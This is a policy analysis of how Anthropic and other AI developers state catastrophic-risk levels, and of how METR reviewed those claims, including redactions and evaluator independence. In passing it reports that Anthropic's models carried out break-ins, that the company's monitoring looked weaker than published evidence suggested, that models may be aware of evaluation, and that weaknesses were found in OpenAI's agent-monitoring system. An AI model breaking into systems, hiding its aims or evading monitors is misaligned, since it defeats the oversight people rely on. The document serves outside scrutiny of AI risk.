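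Executives' public statements have the same problem. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he believed AI could kill everyone, a year after Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate. Amodei answered that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He may have changed his mind, he may have meant a different outcome, or he may think 25 percent is not all that high.

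### METR's reviews of the misalignment rating

METR has usually agreed with Anthropic's ratings but criticised the reasons for them. It accepted the pilot's conclusion. In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, it disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment (METR, 2026).

Its review of the August report was much harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training.

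Anthropic and its reviewers therefore gave the same rating for somewhat different reasons, which affects how long the rating will hold. Limited capability can keep the risk low even if a model is misaligned and poorly monitored, but that protection weakens as models become more capable. An argument based on good alignment might still hold for more capable models, but the reviewers found that part of Anthropic's case inadequate.

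They also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so evidence from those methods would do little to support a bound. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic co-wrote this review a month before he gave his "coin toss" forecast for 2030, and Evan Hubinger reviewed the pilot inside Anthropic before he gave his estimate of the extinction risk. Neither forecast contradicts the ratings, which cover existing models over a short period. But readers told only that an expert agreed the risk was "low" would probably not guess how worried that expert was about the next few years.

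### The objections on automated research

In May, METR (2026) explained why it found that Anthropic's February report didn't support its "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

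Even a small miscount like that matters more in a small survey. Anthropic's survey on productivity with Opus 4.6, for example, had 16 respondents. If 16 people chosen at random all answered "no", the share of the whole group that would answer "yes" could still be as high as 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Staff opinions are also only indirect evidence of what a model can do, since all 16 people can be wrong.

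METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. A model that greatly speeds up human researchers could bring the same dangers sooner, even if it can't replace them.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6 in May, but Anthropic didn't have it when it released the model. A company can be right about a risk without having good grounds for its claim, but a bound is useful only if those grounds are available before the danger arises.

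In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that they appeared to have crossed the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

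### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The disagreement was partly about the size of the speed-up from AI. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unredacted report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the unredacted report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

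Anthropic's public sentence in effect gives a numerical upper bound without a confidence level, and a reader could easily have assumed one of 95 percent. The best estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, confidence in a bound of 2 should be only slightly above 50 percent. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which would justify somewhat more confidence.

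METR then made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR compared recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at about double the earlier pace, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

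Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

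Several other estimates of the speed-up already existed, and they measure different things. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work as a whole by 15 to 20 percent. The 16 staff in the Opus 4.6 survey estimated their own productivity gains at 152 percent on average, which would make them about 2.5 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output if the quality of the code hadn't changed, though his colleagues disagreed with him.

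| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.15–1.2 times | Amodei's estimate of the total speed-up from coding models, February 2026 |
| 2.5 times | Average gain that 16 staff saw in their own productivity with Opus 4.6 |
| More than 2 times | Kwa's estimate of each researcher's output, from the amount of code |
| 1.97 times | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private August report |
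| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement in October 2026 |
| About 12 times | Staff votes on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, October 2026 |

METR treated the last figure as very loose evidence because it came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research as a whole would go. If AI made someone ten times faster at half of their work and no faster at the other half, the whole job would go only 1.8 times faster. Faster coding also doesn't reduce the time research spends waiting for training runs and computing power.

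The statement "AI is speeding up our research" would be true of every row in the table. With the numbers, readers could see that people were measuring different things and that Anthropic's best estimate was almost exactly at the limit it had mentioned. They still couldn't tell how large the speed-up really was or how likely a catastrophe was. METR also estimated that roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI, but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain.

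### The case for words

METR's own Frontier Risk Report can be criticized on similar grounds, because it gave no probabilities either. METR might reasonably answer that it had no estimates reliable enough to publish. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control with confidence even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more powerful. Giving a figure such as 1 in 3,000 would therefore imply knowledge that no assessor has.

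An assessor can also use words to report a judgement without encouraging people to calculate with it. Someone who reads "0.03 percent" may multiply it by eight billion lives, compare it with the risk from asteroids and quote the result in a headline.

An assessor who distrusts an exact figure can publish a range. If Anthropic defined "low" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, it could keep the word and readers would know roughly what it meant. The range would show the uncertainty, and METR could dispute it by saying that the risk might be 1 in 20. Readers could also see that a "low" rating did not meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is a good reason for them to want the range but also gives a company a reason to avoid publishing it.

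Cotra is more concerned about the evidence for companies' claims than their format. She considers their current claims about losing control too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers could form their own view instead of trusting a one-word judgement. Publishing a number as well would help readers see whether the evidence was strong enough.

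### Other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also publish safety frameworks and usually describe safety test results when they release a major model. None of the four stated a maximum probability of catastrophe in the 2025 versions of these frameworks.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind used capability thresholds. OpenAI sorted dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind checked whether a model had reached any of its "critical capability levels". Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. OpenAI and xAI quantified the severity of the harm but not its probability.

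The xAI framework of August 2025 came closest to setting a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. It required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty benchmark. Outsiders can check these limits, which is an advantage over a claim that risk is "low". But the limits only cover how often a model misbehaves in a test. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases on the benchmark would pass, and nobody has shown what annual risk of catastrophe that rate implies.

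Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess them for the Frontier Risk Report, which covered the risk that AI agents inside a company would start operating outside its control. xAI was not among the companies assessed. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of the four had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

### Who can check a claim

Some of the checking happens inside the company. Hubinger and a colleague reviewed the pilot, and Anthropic (2025) gave its internal Stress-Testing Team the full text, including passages removed from the public version. The August report also includes a review by Claude. This may catch errors of logic, but it is a poor safeguard against the main danger the report considers, that a model like Claude is hiding something.

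Outside reviewers can do better if they are free to disagree. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or to veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions at its request. They had seen only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

A veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. If reviews are evenly split between favourable and critical, and companies block half of the critical ones, two-thirds of the published reviews will be favourable and readers will not know about the blocked ones. Anthropic did allow a very critical review to appear, which is good evidence about how it behaves, but weaker evidence about reviewers who softened their criticism in advance or companies that never commissioned a review. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic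 Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

Redactions had a larger effect on METR's study of the research speed-up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

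Anthropic has a reasonable case for the redactions, because a list of what makes AI research faster would help its competitors, and that could increase the risk the assessment was supposed to measure. But the company also benefits commercially from keeping the same facts secret, so outsiders can't tell which motive explains a given redaction. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR concluded that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

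METR also had limited access. Midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A sceptic could reasonably worry most about access, because an evaluator that loses it can no longer do this kind of work, whereas one employee's conflict is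 easier to manage.

METR's results give some reason to trust it. It has criticised Anthropic repeatedly and in detail. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, so it probably wasn't trying to confirm an existing belief. But METR agreed with the overall rating in the pilot, in May, in October and in November. Outsiders can't easily tell honest agreement from reluctance to say that a company is wrong about what matters most. Publishing the evidence would help them tell the difference, and Cotra argues that it would also expose overly friendly evaluators.

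Outside scrutiny can be useful before an evaluator has reached any conclusion. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the transcripts its first scan had missed, which contained the fourth break-in, while gathering material for METR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

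In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that these organizations can publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

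Removing the veto is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. The comparison with bank examiners is less convincing. Examiners work for a public authority that can demand documents and punish a bank, and the bank can't send them away, whereas the AI evaluators are there because the company invited them. How much they can tell the public will depend on what "narrow" means, since Anthropic's redactions in the November study removed most of the best evidence.

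Employees can sometimes reveal what evaluators don't see, but they risk their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. The three also feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

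An outsider can't settle that dispute without seeing the messages. Companies need rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But if staff believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will tell the evaluator less, whichever account is correct. An assessment based on interviews would then look more reassuring even though the risk hadn't changed.

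### Statements with legal consequences

Companies also describe their risks to investors. Anthropic had filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). US law requires a prospectus to warn of the important risks to an investment, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so companies have a reason to be frank there about dangers they might play down elsewhere.

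A prospectus gives a company no reason to estimate the probabilities of the dangers it lists. A broad warning that AI might cause catastrophic harm protects the company from lawsuits whether the probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and a specific figure might later prove wrong. Lawyers also tend to list every danger they can think of. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus can therefore show that the company considers a danger worth disclosing, but they can't support an upper bound on its probability.

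Statements to lawmakers have a different bias, because a company lobbying over regulation has an interest in giving reassuring explanations. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position, according to Mowshowitz.

After METR published its November study, Mowshowitz backed a proposal by journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence. Lawmakers could keep the commercially sensitive parts confidential and have their own experts examine the rest. Anthropic would no longer decide who could check its claims, but Congress would still need experts able to interpret evidence that left both METR and Anthropic's own researchers uncertain.
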